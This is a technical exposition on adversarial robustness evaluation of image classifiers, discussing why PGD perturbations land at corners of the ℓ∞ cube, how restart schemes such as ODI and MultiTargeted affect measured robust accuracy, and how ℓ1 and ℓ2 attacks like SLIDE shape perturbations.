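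Very little of the cube's volume is near its corners, though. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves this by placing a small cube in each corner and adding up the volumes. For CIFAR-10, the fraction of the volume where every coordinate is within 1% of ±ε is 0.01³⁰⁷², or 1 in 10⁶¹⁴⁴. A random perturbation is close to the boundary because about 31 of its coordinates are within 1% of the edge. The other 3,041 are spread evenly over the rest of the range.

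Wegner describes the volume as lying around the middle of the faces. This is useful for picturing how far the volume is from the corners, but it isn't exact, because there is also almost no volume around the centre of a face, where one coordinate is ±ε and all the others are zero.

The distortion ratio measures how close a perturbation is to a corner. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, define it as

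‖δ‖₂ / (ε√d),

the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by the greatest length that the ℓ∞ budget allows. It equals 1 only at a corner. For a uniform random perturbation, the average of δᵢ² is ε²/3, so the ratio is about √(1/3) ≈ 0.58. With 3,072 coordinates it hardly varies, and nearly every random perturbation has a ratio between 0.56 and 0.60.

| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | Coordinates at ±ε | Distortion ratio |
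|---|---|---|
| One coordinate at ε, the rest at zero | 1 | 0.02 |
| Uniform random point | none exactly, about 31 within 1% | 0.58 |
| Coin-flip signs, steps of ε/4, long run | about 683 | 0.65 |
| Corner | 3,072 | 1 |

Volume can therefore explain why perturbations lie near the boundary, but not why they lie near the corners. Even for the boundary the explanation is incomplete, because PGD picks a point at random only when it starts. A random start is almost certain to be near the boundary before the attack computes any gradients, but a run that starts at zero begins at the centre of the cube and can reach the boundary only through its steps.

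### Measurements on image classifiers

Moon and colleagues checked their argument on an adversarially trained wide residual network for CIFAR-10 that Mądry's group had released. They ran PGD until it converged, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and plotted a histogram of the changes it made. They reported that the solutions were mostly at vertices of the cube and that ImageNet gave similar results, but gave no percentage for either dataset.

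"Mostly at vertices" is best read as a statement about individual coordinates, which are what the histogram counts. Suppose each coordinate independently had a 99% chance of being at ±ε. The chance of a perturbation being at an exact corner would be 0.99³⁰⁷², the same 4 in 10¹⁴ as before. The average perturbation would have about 31 coordinates elsewhere, but its distortion ratio would still be at least 0.99, so it would be very close to a corner by that measure.

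A run that Doldo and colleagues recorded on another defended CIFAR-10 model gives a rough estimate of the share of coordinates at the edge. The run ended by alternating between two perturbations, and the cosine between their gradient sign vectors was close to 0.7. For vectors of +1s and −1s, this cosine is 1 − 2k/d, where k of the d signs differ, so about 15% of the signs changed at each step and 85% stayed the same. A coordinate whose gradient keeps its sign can return to the same value only if the projection holds it at the edge. At least 85% of the coordinates were therefore at ±ε, which gives a distortion ratio of at least 0.92. This is only one run, but the share is far above the 22% expected if each sign were a coin flip.

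Tsiligkaridis and Roberts studied the link between gradient signs and corners with the Frank-Wolfe attack, a relative of PGD that needs no projection. At each step, the attack finds the corner that would be best if the loss were linear and moves part of the way towards it:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γ · ε · sign(g).

The result is a weighted average of all the corners that the attack has moved toward. If a coordinate's sign changes between corners, its average falls strictly between −ε and +ε. For two equally weighted corners that differ in k of the d coordinates, the distortion ratio is √(1 − k/d), which is 0.95 if 10% of the signs change and 0.84 if 30% do. The ratio can be 1 only if no sign changes, in which case the attack ends at the same corner as FGSM. With PGD, the ratio can be 1 even if signs change, because a coordinate like C can reverse and still reach the other edge.

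They then ran 20-step Frank-Wolfe attacks on CIFAR-10 models of three architectures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The distortion ratio was close to 1 on adversarially trained models and clearly lower on ordinary models, even though the perturbations used nearly the full budget on both. An attack can therefore reach the boundary on both kinds of model but approach the corners only on adversarially trained ones.

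The ratio also dropped when a model trained on FGSM examples suddenly lost its resistance to multi-step attacks. More than 30% of signs changed between steps on these models, compared with as few as 10% on more robust ones.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts caution that the same reasoning does not apply to PGD, because choosing a large step, such as 2ε, can maximise its distortion ratio. This is less of a concern for smaller steps. With a step of ε/4, inconsistent gradient signs would leave the ratio near 0.65, so a ratio above 0.9 is still evidence that the signs are consistent.

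Consistent gradients do not necessarily make a model robust. A linear classifier has perfectly consistent gradients and can be very easy to fool. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* makes a similar point about two adversarially trained models that classify small grey images of clothing. Gradients at successive PGD steps were about equally well aligned in both models, but robust accuracy differed substantially.

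### Searching the corners without gradients

If good perturbations are at the corners, an attacker can search the corners directly. Moon and colleagues did this for the black-box setting, where the attacker can query the model for its loss but cannot compute gradients. They turned the problem into the choice of a set S:

- every coordinate in S gets +ε;
- every other coordinate gets −ε;
- F(S) is the loss of the resulting image, and the attacker wants the S that makes it largest.

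There are 2ᵈ possible sets S of coordinates to set to +ε, too many to try them all, so Moon and colleagues improve one set step by step. They add a coordinate to S if switching it from −ε to +ε raises the loss, and remove one if switching it back does. The search has reached a local optimum when no single switch raises the loss.

This kind of search has a guarantee when F is submodular, meaning that adding an element helps less as the set grows. Moon and colleagues show that F need not be submodular, using an example with two pixels. Switching one pixel to +ε raises the loss by 0.57 if the other is at −ε, but by 1.43 if the other is already at +ε. They argue that the method still works well if such violations are mild. In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the search reached slightly higher losses than PGD, even though it considered only corners.

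Testing every coordinate separately would take too many queries, so the search starts with square blocks of pixels, each within one colour channel. On CIFAR-10 each block is 4 × 4, which gives 192 blocks to switch instead of 3,072 coordinates. The search later divides each block into four and continues from the best pattern so far, although most successful attacks end before the blocks become very small. It also stores each block's last measured gain and retests the most promising blocks first.

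They compared the search with PGD, which had access to gradients, and with Bandits and NES, which estimate gradients from queries. The table gives the share of correctly classified images on which each attack fooled the model.

| Model | Budget | Query limit | PGD | Corner search | Bandits | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 20,000 | 47.2% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 29.5% |
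| ImageNet, undefended | 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.03 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 95.9% | 91.3% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.01 | 10,000 | 99.5% | 81.3% | 72.4% | 48.2% |

On the defended CIFAR-10 model, the corner search fooled only eight more images out of 1,000 than PGD did, and PGD took just 20 steps. Even so, the result means that restricting the attack to corners did little to weaken it on this model. The search needed an average of 1,261 queries for each success, compared with 1,877 for Bandits.

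On ImageNet at the smallest budget, the search fell 18 percentage points behind PGD. The images on which it failed may still have had adversarial corners, since it could have run out of queries before its blocks were small enough to find them. The search also never tries perturbations in the interior, so the experiment provides no information about harmful ones there.

### A theorem for wide networks

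The linear argument explains where a good perturbation would be, but it does not prove that PGD gets there on a network whose loss is not linear. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved a result of this kind for a simple network with an ℓ2 budget. The network has one hidden layer of m units and a single output:

f(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ · log(1 + exp(wᵣ·x)).

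The softplus function, log(1 + eᵗ), is a smooth version of the ReLU. The weights are random, as at the start of training. Each entry of wᵣ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each aᵣ is +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. The attacker maximises the squared error (y − f(x + δ))², starting from a random point inside the ball and taking steps proportional to the raw gradient.

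The theorem requires m to be at least of order d^(5/2), ε to be below a threshold of order 1/(log m)², and the step size η to be small. The error |y − f(x + δ)| must also stay between two positive constants throughout the ball. Under these conditions, with high probability, PGD takes order 1/η² steps to reach a point on the sphere ‖δ‖₂ = ε that is within order √η of a local maximum.

The path leaves the interior because the gradient never vanishes there. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared error is −2(y − f) times the gradient of the network's output. The first factor is bounded away from zero by assumption. The second is a sum over very many random hidden units, and its length is nearly constant throughout the small ball. Each interior step therefore raises the loss by at least a fixed multiple of η. Since the loss is bounded on the ball, the path must reach the sphere.

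On the sphere, projection removes the outward part of each step, so only the sideways part moves the perturbation. The attack can therefore stop only where the gradient is perpendicular to the sphere. Such a point might be a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions along the sphere and falls in others. Deng and colleagues prove that no saddle points exist under their conditions.

The reason is that the sphere curves more sharply than the loss. Suppose the gradient g points straight outwards. Moving a short distance s along the sphere also moves the perturbation inwards by about s²/(2ε), which lowers the loss by about ‖g‖s²/(2ε). If H is the largest curvature of the loss, bending can restore at most Hs²/2. The point is therefore a local maximum whenever

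‖g‖ > Hε.

This condition has the same form as the one for a single coordinate's best value to lie at the edge of the cube, and it also holds when ε is small. Where the gradient points inwards, the same comparison gives a local minimum, and Deng and colleagues prove that a path starting inside the ball stays away from these points. For a still smaller ε, the sphere has only one local maximum, which is therefore the best perturbation in the whole ball.

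The theorem's conditions are far from those of the networks that people evaluate. For CIFAR-10, d^(5/2) is about 500 million hidden units, ignoring any constant factor. The proof does not cover deeper networks, and it relies on random weights, which training soon changes. Training also reduces the error, so the assumption that the error stays away from zero becomes harder to satisfy. Deng and colleagues expected PGD to slow down as a result.

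Their experiments with a deeper network on handwritten digits support this expectation. When they started PGD at points where the loss was lowest, it escaped them easily early in adversarial training but much less easily after many rounds. The theorem concerns a round ball and raw gradients. Because a ball has no corners, the theorem supports the claim about the boundary but does not prove the one about corners.

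### When perturbations stop short of the corners

In the three-pixel example, where PGD reached (8, −4, −2) with a budget of 8, the perturbation is on the boundary of the cube but not at a corner. Only the first coordinate reached the limit of 8. The second stopped at −4 because the pixel could not go below zero, and the third was moving around a peak in the loss at −1.

A peak within the range can keep a coordinate away from the edge indefinitely, as happened to B. If every coordinate had such a peak, the best perturbation would be in the interior, and PGD with a fixed step would move around it without settling. Doldo and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but note that such a maximum might make the model less confident without changing its answer. They did not observe such cycles, but their absence does not rule out adversarial examples in the interior.

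Early stopping has a larger effect. In Doldo and colleagues' experiments, the median successful attack took two or three steps. An attack that starts from zero and takes steps of ε/4 can move each coordinate by at most 0.75ε in three steps. At least half of the successful perturbations were therefore strictly inside the cube, with distortion ratios of at most 0.75, and the robustness radius of the corresponding images was at most 0.75ε.

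A program that always runs every step would have kept pushing the same perturbations towards the edge. Whether PGD's adversarial examples appear to lie on the boundary therefore depends partly on when the program stops. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence, which favours extreme values. A run can also end before a perturbation reaches the edge if its steps are too small or too few to cover the distance ε.

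The pixel-range constraint can shorten the range of some coordinates, so the allowed set is a box that may be smaller than the cube. For example, the perturbation of a completely black pixel can range only from 0 to +ε. The linear argument still leads to a corner, but of this box rather than the cube.

This can matter a great deal for images of white digits on a black background. Suppose that 80% of an image's pixels are exactly zero and that a gradient step would lower half of them if it could. Those pixels, 40% of the total, would stay at zero. Even if all the others changed by ±ε, the distortion ratio would be only √0.6 ≈ 0.77, although every coordinate would be at the end of its own range. A histogram of the changes would have a large spike at zero, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of interior solutions. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing each coordinate with the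 limits for that pixel instead of with ±ε.

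## What different starting points and target classes find

In the harder version of the three-pixel example, PGD failed from one starting point and would have succeeded from another. A restart helps only if it leads the attack to a perturbation that earlier runs didn't reach. Whether it does depends on the model and on how the evaluator chooses the starting points.

### A hundred thousand restarts

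Mądry and colleagues took five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the cube around each image, and ran it from each point until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses formed a narrow peak with no outliers, both on ordinary networks and on adversarially trained ones, where the losses were much lower.

Mądry and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance and the angle between the end points of every pair of runs. The distances were close to what would be expected for two random points in the cube, and the angles were close to 90°. On the straight line between two end points, the loss was highest at the ends and dipped in the middle, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. PGD had therefore found many separate peaks of about the same height.

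The angles also show a limit of the linear argument for corners. If the gradient were the same throughout the cube, sign steps would take every run to the same corner. The end points are instead at right angles to each other, so the gradient's signs depend on where in the cube the attack is.

### How far apart two corners are

Mądry and colleagues did not publish the distances themselves, but the reference values are easy to work out. Suppose a and b are two uniform random points in the cube. Each coordinate has an average square of ε²/3, so the difference aᵢ − bᵢ has an average square of 2ε²/3. Adding up d coordinates gives a distance of about

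ε√(2d/3).

If a and b are random corners instead, the difference in each coordinate is 0 half the time and 2ε the other half. Its average square is 2ε², and the distance is about

ε√(2d),

which is √3 ≈ 1.73 times as large. The expected angle is 90° in both cases, because aᵢbᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative. With 3,072 coordinates, the angle typically varies by about one degree and the distances by about 1%. The angle therefore cannot tell corners from random points, but the distance can.

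| Pair of perturbations | Distance, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) | Distance, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random points in the cube | 1.42 | 6.9 | 90° |
| Two random corners | 2.46 | 11.9 | 90° |
| Two corners that differ in a sixth of their signs | 1.42 | 6.9 | 48° |

The published description, taken literally, is inconsistent with perturbations at corners. Two perturbations at right angles, each with distortion ratio r, are r · ε√(2d) apart, so a distance of ε√(2d/3) gives r = 0.58, the ratio of a random point. The third row shows that corners can be that close together if they share most of their signs, but the angle between them is then far below 90°.

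Pixel clipping may explain part of the discrepancy on MNIST. Suppose again that 80% of an image's pixels are black, so their perturbations can range only from 0 to ε. Two random corners of this smaller box are about 7.5 apart, close to the 6.9 for random points in the full cube. But the angle between the corners is only 71°, because two perturbations that can only brighten the same pixels tend to point in similar directions. Clipping the random points as well reduces the distance between them to about 4.6. Mądry and colleagues do not say whether they accounted for clipping in their expected distance. Photographs like those in CIFAR-10 usually have far fewer pixels at exactly 0 or 1, so clipping explains little there.

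Without the numbers, "close to" could cover a wide range. The angles are good evidence that different starts lead to different perturbations, but the histogram by Moon and colleagues and the gradient signs in Doldo and colleagues' run are more direct evidence about corners.

### Why similar losses do not prove that the attack found the worst case

If 100,000 random starts all miss a higher peak, we can be 95% confident that a random start reaches it less than about three times in 100,000. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a peak can be much harder to reach than that. Suppose that PGD finds it only if 20 particular coordinates each start in the correct half of their range. A random start then has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of finding the peak, or about one in a million, and 100,000 restarts would miss it 91% of the time. Five images are also too few to reliably estimate how many of the 10,000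 in a test set have such peaks. On Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network, measured accuracy was nearly three percentage points lower with twenty runs than with one, so the attack's success on some images depended on the starting point.

On other networks, PGD's result depends almost entirely on its starting point. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined defences that take little compute and penalise a network during training for producing large logits (logit squeezing) or for producing different logits on different images (clean logit pairing). They ran PGD 10,000 times on individual MNIST images, from different starting points, and plotted the final losses. On some images, only some starting points led to a loss above −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. A loss above that value guarantees a misclassification, because the true class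 then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability.

They then measured accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3, with larger steps in the last two attacks:

| Network | 40 steps, 1 run | 200 steps, 1 run | 200 steps, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

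The narrow spread of final losses is therefore specific to the networks that Mądry and colleagues tested, and an evaluator can't assume that a new defence will show it. Even the adversarially trained network lost 4.7 points when the attack used the extra restarts.

Similar losses can also be misleading when comparing models. The two clothing classifiers in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* had similar average loss curves but different robust accuracy. Average loss does not show how many images were misclassified.

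### Starts that spread the model's outputs

Uniform random starts have a weakness that more restarts do not fix. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel, so the starts may be far apart as images but look almost the same to the model. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed choosing starts that produce different outputs instead. Their method, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, giving a vector w. It then pushes the logits in the direction w:

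v = ∇ₓ(w·f(x + δ)) / ‖∇ₓ(w·f(x + δ))‖₂,

δ ← P( δ + η · sign(v) ).

For example, with three classes and w = (−0.5, 0.8, 0.1), the push lowers the first logit relative to the second. After two such steps, ordinary PGD starts from the resulting perturbation. Each restart draws a new w. Tashiro and colleagues set η = ε, so two steps can move a coordinate across its full range of 2ε, and any coordinate whose step has the same sign both times ends at the edge of that range. ODI therefore tends to start PGD near a corner, and w determines which one.

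They drew ten starts for each of 100 images on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The average distance between the logits of two starts was 6.41 with ODI and 0.38 with uniform starts. Taking two ordinary PGD steps from uniform starts gave only 0.43, so the difference comes from the random direction, not the additional steps. They also plotted the margin losses of 100 starts on a single image. Uniform starts clustered around −1.0, whereas ODI starts were spread widely, and their losses remained more varied after PGD had run. The narrow peaks that Mądry and colleagues saw may therefore be partly due to how they chose their starting points.

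Tashiro and colleagues then compared the two methods with equal computation, using two fewer PGD steps to offset the two ODI steps. With 20 restarts, ODI lowered measured accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, from 43.5% to 42.3% on a defended ImageNet model, and only from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. The first ODI run was sometimes worse than a uniform one, because a single random direction may not help the attack, but ODI's advantage appeared with more restarts.

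The gains were larger on some newer defences. Across six CIFAR-10 models, going from one uniform start to 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and replacing the 20 uniform starts with ODI starts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points. With ODI starts, the top two models swapped places, and the third-placed model fell to last as its accuracy dropped from 56.49% to 39.52%.

Choosing directions at random leaves room for improvement. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 defended models and collected the directions that led to adversarial examples. These directions were not uniformly distributed, and their bias differed between models. On some models, they lowered the true class's logit and raised the wrong class's, as expected. On others, they raised the true class's logit, which Liu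 and colleagues suspect is a sign of gradient masking. Their attack records the successful directions in its first run and favours similar ones afterwards.

As a check, they also tried favouring the opposite directions. On seven of the 11 models, the choice hardly mattered. Compared with random directions, the learned ones lowered accuracy by at most 0.18 points and the reversed ones raised it by at most 0.37. On the other four, the reversed directions raised measured accuracy by 2.2 to 14.8 points, so an unlucky choice of starting points could make those models look much more robust than they are.

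### One run for each wrong class

An attack can also fail because it pursues the wrong class. Take a linear model with three classes and one input coordinate, where δ can range from −1 to 1 and the true class is 0. Suppose that

z₁ − z₀ = −1.5 + δ and z₂ − z₀ = −1.5 − 2δ.

The margin loss is the larger of z₁ − z₀ and z₂ − z₀. When δ starts positive, z₁ is larger than z₂, so PGD increases δ to 1, where the loss is −0.5 and the model is still correct. When δ starts negative, z₂ is larger, and PGD moves δ to −1, where the loss is +0.5 and the model is wrong. Half of all random starts therefore fail, and two random starts include at least one success 75% of the time. A run that maximizes only z₂ − z₀ always succeeds.

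Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, used an example of this kind to motivate MultiTargeted, an attack that gives each wrong class t its own run with the loss

z_t − z_y.

The attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong answer. Gowal and colleagues prove that it finds the best perturbation if the model is linear throughout the allowed set, the set is convex, and there are at least C − 1 runs, one for each wrong class. The cube and the pixel-range constraint together form a convex set, so for ordinary ℓ∞ attacks only linearity is in doubt. The proof relies on the fact that every local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is also a global maximum. Given enough steps, each run therefore reaches the highest possible value of its own logit difference, and the largest of these values is the highest possible margin. The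 margin loss is the maximum of several linear functions, so it can have a separate peak for each class, and where PGD ends depends on where it starts.

They checked how often this matters by generating a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input coordinate. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. In tests with more classes, PGD also did worse when fewer of them were reachable. A good defence leaves few classes reachable, so this weakness is most serious for the models that evaluators most want to measure correctly.

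Neural networks are not linear, so the guarantee does not cover them, but MultiTargeted should do well on networks that are nearly linear inside the cube. Gowal and colleagues compared it with carefully tuned PGD, using the same number of gradient computations for each. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group had an accuracy of 44.51% under PGD and 44.05% under MultiTargeted. A network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had 53.70% and 53.07%. Adding more uniform restarts to PGD had almost no effect on their CIFAR-10 models, and one MultiTargeted run per class was stronger than hundreds of ordinary runs.

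MNIST gave the opposite result, with accuracy of 88.21% under PGD and 88.43% under MultiTargeted. To explain this, Gowal and colleagues measured how much the logit gradients varied across a hundred random points around each of ten images. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 models were close to linear, but the MNIST network was not. On a less linear network, each class needs many starts, and dividing a fixed number of runs among nine classes leaves too few for each. Results on a smaller, more nearly linear MNIST network fitted this explanation, since MultiTargeted lowered accuracy further than PGD did, to 73.56% compared with 74.13%.

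Tashiro and colleagues suggested that ODI helps more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST because the CIFAR-10 network is more non-linear. This explanation is less convincing because Gowal and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 network to be closer to linear around the images. Random output directions may help by steering different runs towards different wrong classes, as MultiTargeted does deliberately.

The choice of targets can change a conclusion about a defence. Gowal and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks trained in the same way, one with extra blocks meant to remove noise from its internal signals. The network with these blocks appeared more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

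Attacking every wrong class on ImageNet would take 999 runs per image, so evaluators select a few. Gowal and colleagues take the classes with the highest logits. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) also ranks the classes by predicted probability, attacks them in that order and stops at the first success. But the wrong class with the highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. In a linear model, the required budget is the logit gap divided by the ℓ1 norm of the weight difference, so a class that trails by 2 with a norm of 10 requires 0.2, while one that trails by 5 with a norm of 50 requires 0.1. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but a targeted attack succeeded with the classes ranked 18th and 52nd. AutoAttack's targeted runs try only the nine highest-ranked wrong classes.

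### Perturbing a batch of images together

PGD attacks each image separately. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, instead look for a distribution of perturbed images that raises the average loss while moving away from the distribution of the original data. In practice, they represent the distribution by a batch of M images and update them together. For image i, the step is

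xᵢ ← P( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇L(xᵢ) + (c/M) Σⱼ [ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ∇L(xⱼ) + ∇ₓⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ] ) ),

where x is now the perturbed image and P returns it to the cube around its own original and to the pixel range. The kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂²/h) is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones.

Inside the sign, ∇L(xᵢ) is the ordinary PGD gradient. The first term in the sum adds the gradients of similar images, so a direction that harms one handwritten 3 also influences the attack on another. The second term equals (2/h)(xᵢ − xⱼ)K(xᵢ, xⱼ) and pushes similar images apart. The constant c sets the weight of the sum. The attack becomes ordinary PGD when c = 0, and also when M = 1, because the sum then contains only a multiple of the image's own gradient, which leaves the sign unchanged.

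Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on networks that Mądry's group had put forward as a public challenge. On MNIST, with 200 steps and 50 restarts, it lowered accuracy to 88.79%, compared with 89.49% for PGD. A single run lowered accuracy to about 90.5%, compared with 92.5% for PGD. On ten images where PGD had failed from all 50 starts, the attack succeeded with perturbations concentrated around the digit, while PGD's were scattered across the image.

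The advantage almost disappeared on CIFAR-10. A single run left accuracy at 44.98%, compared with 45.09% for PGD, a difference of 11 images in 10,000. Ten restarts lowered it to 44.71%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images are too varied for a batch to represent their distribution well. Handwritten digits are much more alike, so the gradient for one is more useful for perturbing others.

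They described their method as the only first-order ℓ∞ attack that could outperform PGD. Gowal and colleagues later showed that some of the gap came from PGD's settings. On the same MNIST network, their tuned PGD lowered accuracy to 89.03% with half as many steps per run, and to 88.21% with far more restarts.

### What a restart costs

ODI adds two forward and backward passes to the T passes that a uniform restart uses, unless the evaluator shortens PGD to compensate. A MultiTargeted run takes the same amount of computation as an ordinary run, but covering every class takes at least nine runs on CIFAR-10. The distributional attack also compares every pair of images in the batch at every step. A batch of 200 images requires 40,000 kernel values, which is manageable, but a batch of all 10,000 test images would require 100 million. Zheng and colleagues therefore used batches of 100 to 200.

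All the results in the next table are for the challenge networks from Mądry's group. The table also gives the maximum number of gradient computations per image.

| Network | Attack | Steps × runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, uniform starts | 20 × 20 = 400 | 46.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, ODI starts | 20 × 20 = 400 | 44.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, ODI starts, tuned | 150 × 20 = 3,000 | 44.00% |
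| CIFAR-10 | PGD, uniform starts, tuned | 1,000 × 180 = 180,000 | 44.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 = 180,000 | 44.05% |
| MNIST | PGD, uniform starts | 200 × 50 = 10,000 | 89.49% |
| MNIST | Distributional attack | 200 × 50 = 10,000 | 88.79% |
| MNIST | PGD, ODI starts, tuned | 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million | 88.13% |
| MNIST | PGD, uniform starts, tuned | 1,000 × 1,800 = 1.8 million | 88.21% |
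| MNIST | MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 1,800 = 1.8 million | 88.43% |

On CIFAR-10, 400 computations with ODI starts were slightly more effective than 180,000 with uniform ones. On MNIST, no choice of starts or targets replaced a very large number of restarts. The differences are small, and even the strongest of these attacks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only about two points below the result for 20 uniform starts. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture therefore held up fairly well on their own network, but much less well on some of the later defences that Tashiro and colleagues attacked.

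Other methods reduce the computation needed to search widely. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that conjugate-gradient attacks, which change the step rule, vary the model's outputs within a single run, so they don't need restarts to vary them. Liu and colleagues stop attacking the images with the lowest losses at each restart and use those steps on the others. They count the abandoned images as robust, so the measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound. Doldo and colleagues point out that stopping PGD as soon as it repeats a perturbation also leaves time for more random starts.

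## How the norm and the solver shape the perturbations found

An ℓ∞ attack finds a different perturbation when the starting point or target class changes, but the new one usually still consists of thousands of small changes of similar size. Perturbations found for the same classifier with an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget look quite different. The algorithm that searches the norm ball also affects which perturbation is found, especially when the budget is much larger than the smallest perturbation that would work.

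### Dense, uneven and sparse perturbations

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, measure the shape of a perturbation by dividing its ℓ1 norm by its ℓ2 norm:

‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂.

If k coordinates change by equal amounts and the rest don't change, this ratio is √k, so its square roughly counts the coordinates that change substantially. The ratio ranges from 1, when only one coordinate changes, to √d, when all d change equally. This maximum is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image.

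Even for a linear loss, the best perturbation has a different shape under each of the three norms. Suppose four coordinates have gradients of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the budget is 1.

| Norm | Best perturbation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| ℓ2 | (0.85, 0.43, 0.21, 0.21) | 1.71 |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

The difference comes from how each norm limits changes to the coordinates. Under ℓ∞, changing one coordinate by less than the limit does not allow larger changes to the others. Under ℓ2, doubling a change to a coordinate quadruples its contribution to the squared norm, which favours spreading the changes out. Under ℓ1, a change of a given size adds the same amount to the norm wherever it is made, so spreading it across coordinates does not reduce the norm.

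On real networks, ℓ2 perturbations are dense but very uneven. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.83. Spread evenly, that budget would change every coordinate by 0.015. The largest change to a single coordinate in each perturbation averaged 0.075 on an undefended network and 0.2 on one trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

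The pixel-range constraint makes ℓ1 perturbations less sparse than the table suggests. A common ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, but no colour value can change by more than 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that the best perturbation for a linear loss moves the coordinate with the largest gradient to its pixel limit, then the next largest, and so on until the budget is used up. If pixel values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, each coordinate can move by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 changes about 24 coordinates, which is still under 1% of the image.

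### Sparse ℓ1 Descent

The steepest ℓ1 step changes only one coordinate, so changing 24 coordinates would take at least 24 steps, and more if some early steps changed the wrong ones. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) introduced Sparse ℓ1 Descent (SLIDE), an ℓ1 attack designed to be fast enough to use during training. Each step works as follows.

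1. Compute the gradient, and ignore any coordinate whose pixel is already at 0 or 1 and would have to move further out.
2. Select the k coordinates with the largest gradients in absolute value. The user sets k through a percentile, so the 99th percentile selects about 31 of the 3,072 coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image.
3. Move each selected coordinate by γ/k in the direction of its gradient's sign. The whole step then has an ℓ1 length of γ.
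4. Project the perturbation onto the ℓ1 ball.

The projection keeps the perturbation sparse even though each step changes many coordinates. It subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets to zero any change smaller than that amount. With a budget of 4, for example, (3, 2, 0.5) becomes (2.5, 1.5, 0). Small changes disappear unless later steps keep adding to them.

SLIDE outperformed both the one-coordinate step and an ℓ1 version of the Frank-Wolfe attack, and it was competitive with an optimisation attack that needs more computation. Croce and Hein later found two weaknesses in it. SLIDE uses the same k for every image, but the best number of coordinates depends on the gradient and on how far each pixel can change before it reaches the limit of its range. SLIDE also projects onto the ℓ1 ball before clipping to the pixel range, which can leave much of the ℓ1 budget unused.

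Suppose the ℓ1 budget is 0.6, the proposed perturbation is (0.8, 0.4), and the first pixel can rise by only 0.1. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball gives (0.5, 0.1), and clipping to the valid pixel range then gives (0.1, 0.1), which uses a third of the budget. The nearest point that satisfies both constraints is (0.1, 0.4). Croce and Hein give an exact projection that takes about as long to compute, and it improved nearly every ℓ1 attack they tried. Each step of their own attack changes a fifth of the coordinates at first and fewer as the attack runs. By the end, the steps change roughly 2ε coordinates on average, close to the number the linear calculation predicts.

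### A general-purpose solver

PGD relies on a formula for the projection, so people mostly use it with the three common norms. Liang and colleagues built an alternative, PWCF, on PyGRANSO, a general-purpose program for constrained optimisation. PWCF can leave the allowed set during the search. It chooses each direction by balancing a higher loss against the total constraint violation, and uses earlier gradients to estimate curvature. A line search then sets the step length.

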